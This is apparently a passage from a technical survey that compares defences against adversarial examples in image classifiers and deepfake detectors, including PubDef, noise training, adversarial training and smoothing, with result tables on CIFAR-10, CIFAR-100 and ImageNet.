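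The comparison with adversarial training probably exaggerates PubDef's lead on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The rival ImageNet network kept 36.2% accuracy under transferred attacks, close to the 34.96% that Croce and colleagues list for it on RobustBench under white-box AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 figures are similarly close, at 32.8% and 31.85%. Transferred attacks almost never do as much damage as white-box ones. Half of the public surrogates came from RobustBench, which also supplied the rival networks, so one surrogate may have been the rival itself or a close relative, although the formal definition of the game rules out using the rival itself. In that case, a network trained the same way but with private weights would do better than the table suggests. The CIFAR-10 figures, 68.8% and 58.04%, are far enough apart that they don't suggest this problem.

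PubDef scored 31.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 when its training left out the corruption-resistant model, so adversarial examples from such models differ enough from other models' examples to get past a defence that wasn't trained on them. RobustBench's list of corruption-resistant models includes Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with Gaussian noise on half of its images, so an attacker can download a noise-trained surrogate.

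### PubDef against stronger attackers

White-box PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. A noise-trained network does little better, since LISArD's ResNet-18 kept 11.84% under white-box AutoAttack.

PubDef is also weak against query-based attacks. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries of the Square Attack cut its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. When Sitawarin and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 to every input at test time, accuracy under the attack rose to 79.8% for PubDef and 78.9% for adversarial training. An undefended network with the same noise kept 66.2%, so most of PubDef's gain came from the noise. The noise also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, removing most of its advantage over adversarial training, which had 85.0%.

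*PUBDEF* does not test a gray-box attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's own data. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could do this and might get past the defence. The attacker could also copy PubDef's training procedure, since its components are public. If a surrogate matches the target well, nothing in the target's weights limits the damage, which is also true of noise training.

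Training a PubDef network for fifty passes takes about half as long as adversarial training. If one pass of adversarial training takes time T, making PubDef's training examples takes 16T once, and each later pass takes about 0.2T. The total is about 26T, compared with 50T for adversarial training. A second PubDef network can reuse the same examples.

### Transferred attacks on strong adversarially trained networks

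A transferred attack should not push an adversarially trained network's accuracy much below its measured white-box accuracy. *RobustBlack* measured how far above that level these networks stay under such attacks, using the ImageNet budget of 4/255.

LGV is a transfer attack that collects many variants of its surrogate by training it further. It succeeded nearly 90% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50, but 2% to 3% of the time against an adversarially trained one. The table compares success rates on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and on Swin-L, a much stronger transformer. BASES and TREMBA combine several surrogates with feedback from the target.

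| Target | AutoAttack (white-box) | LGV | BASES | TREMBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 43.8% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 16.1% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 26.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 8.7% |

The surrogates here were ordinary networks. When the attacker used robust surrogates instead, BASES's success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, which is still about half of AutoAttack's rate.

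A model with high accuracy under AutoAttack may not rank high against transferred attacks. MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of a hardened network and an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy of RobustBench's ImageNet entries (81.48%) and a robust accuracy of 58.50%. Yet in *RobustBlack*, several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they did much older adversarially trained ResNets, probably because its ordinary network resembles an ordinary surrogate.

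*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network, with its 73.71% robust accuracy, first on CIFAR-10. The best entries that Croce and colleagues list for the other L∞ tests are:

- on ImageNet at 4/255, a Swin-L with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy;
- on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

These are large networks, and a small one gives a fairer comparison with noise training. A PreActResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18, reaches 87.35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training with generated images. LISArD's ResNet-18 has almost the same clean accuracy, 87.22%, but the adversarially trained network keeps 58.50% accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, about five times as much as LISArD's.

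Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy less than it used to. Bunzel found that the ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% accuracy on unaltered images, about 4.6 points below the median ordinary model trained without extra data. One ImageNet model scored 0.39 points higher than the ordinary version of its architecture.

### When the architecture or the images differ

Serrano and colleagues tested eleven kinds of adversarial training on their five deepfake detectors. Each training set was 80% clean and 20% adversarial. The adversarial examples came from one or more attacks and were made on the detector's own architecture or on several. The table gives average attack success rates for FGSM, PGD and FPBA, so lower rates mean a better defence.

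| Examples used in training | Same architecture | Different architecture | Same architecture, other dataset | Different architecture, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| Three attacks, own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
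| Three attacks, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Serrano and colleagues call the first column white-box, but they made all the attacked images on undefended detectors. In that column, every row except the first is a gray-box test, because the detector was retrained from scratch and its weights differ from the attacker's. The 1.1% therefore shows resistance to attacks made on an undefended surrogate, much like LISArD's 84%. It does not show how well the detector would resist an attacker who has the defended weights.

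The low rates also depend on which attacks the detectors were trained on. Detectors trained on PGD and FGSM examples still failed on 35.7% of FPBA images in the first column.

On images from another dataset, most kinds of training made the detectors slightly worse. This may be partly because the study counts an attack as successful even when the detector would have mislabelled the image anyway. Without an attack, the detectors gave a random fake a higher score than a random real image only about 80% of the time on the second dataset, compared with about 95% on the dataset they were trained on. Adversarial training barely changed the 95% figure. Costa and colleagues tested LISArD only on images from the same source as its training set, so its protection on unfamiliar images is equally uncertain.

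### The defences side by side

In the table below, only rows from the same test are comparable, because the tests use different networks, budgets and attacks. All percentages are accuracies, except that the learning-rate test counts unchanged labels rather than correct ones. The white-box figure for adversarial training in the PubDef test comes from RobustBench. The smoothing figure is certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5.

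| Test | Defence | Clean | Transfer | Queries | White-box | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubDef, CIFAR-10 | None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0% | ordinary |
| PubDef, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% | 58.0% | 50T |
| PubDef, CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 8.8% | 0% | 26T |
| LISArD, CIFAR-10 | Noise training with similarity loss | 87.2% | 84.2% | not tested | 11.8% | 25 s per pass |
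| LISArD, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial distillation (DGAD) | 87.5% | 85.8% | not tested | 52.3% | 9 min 54 s per pass |
| Learning rate, CIFAR-10 | Very low learning rate | 83% | 48% | 13% | not tested | ordinary |
| Learning rate, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% | not tested | high |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Ensemble adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | not tested | about 35% | 280 passes, against 187 for single-step |
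| Checkpoints, CIFAR-10 | Gray-box adversarial training | not given | 79.3%, FGSM only | not tested | FGSM only | one network plus saved copies |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | Noise training and majority vote | 44–67% | 49% certified | 49% certified | 49% certified | low, but slow to run |
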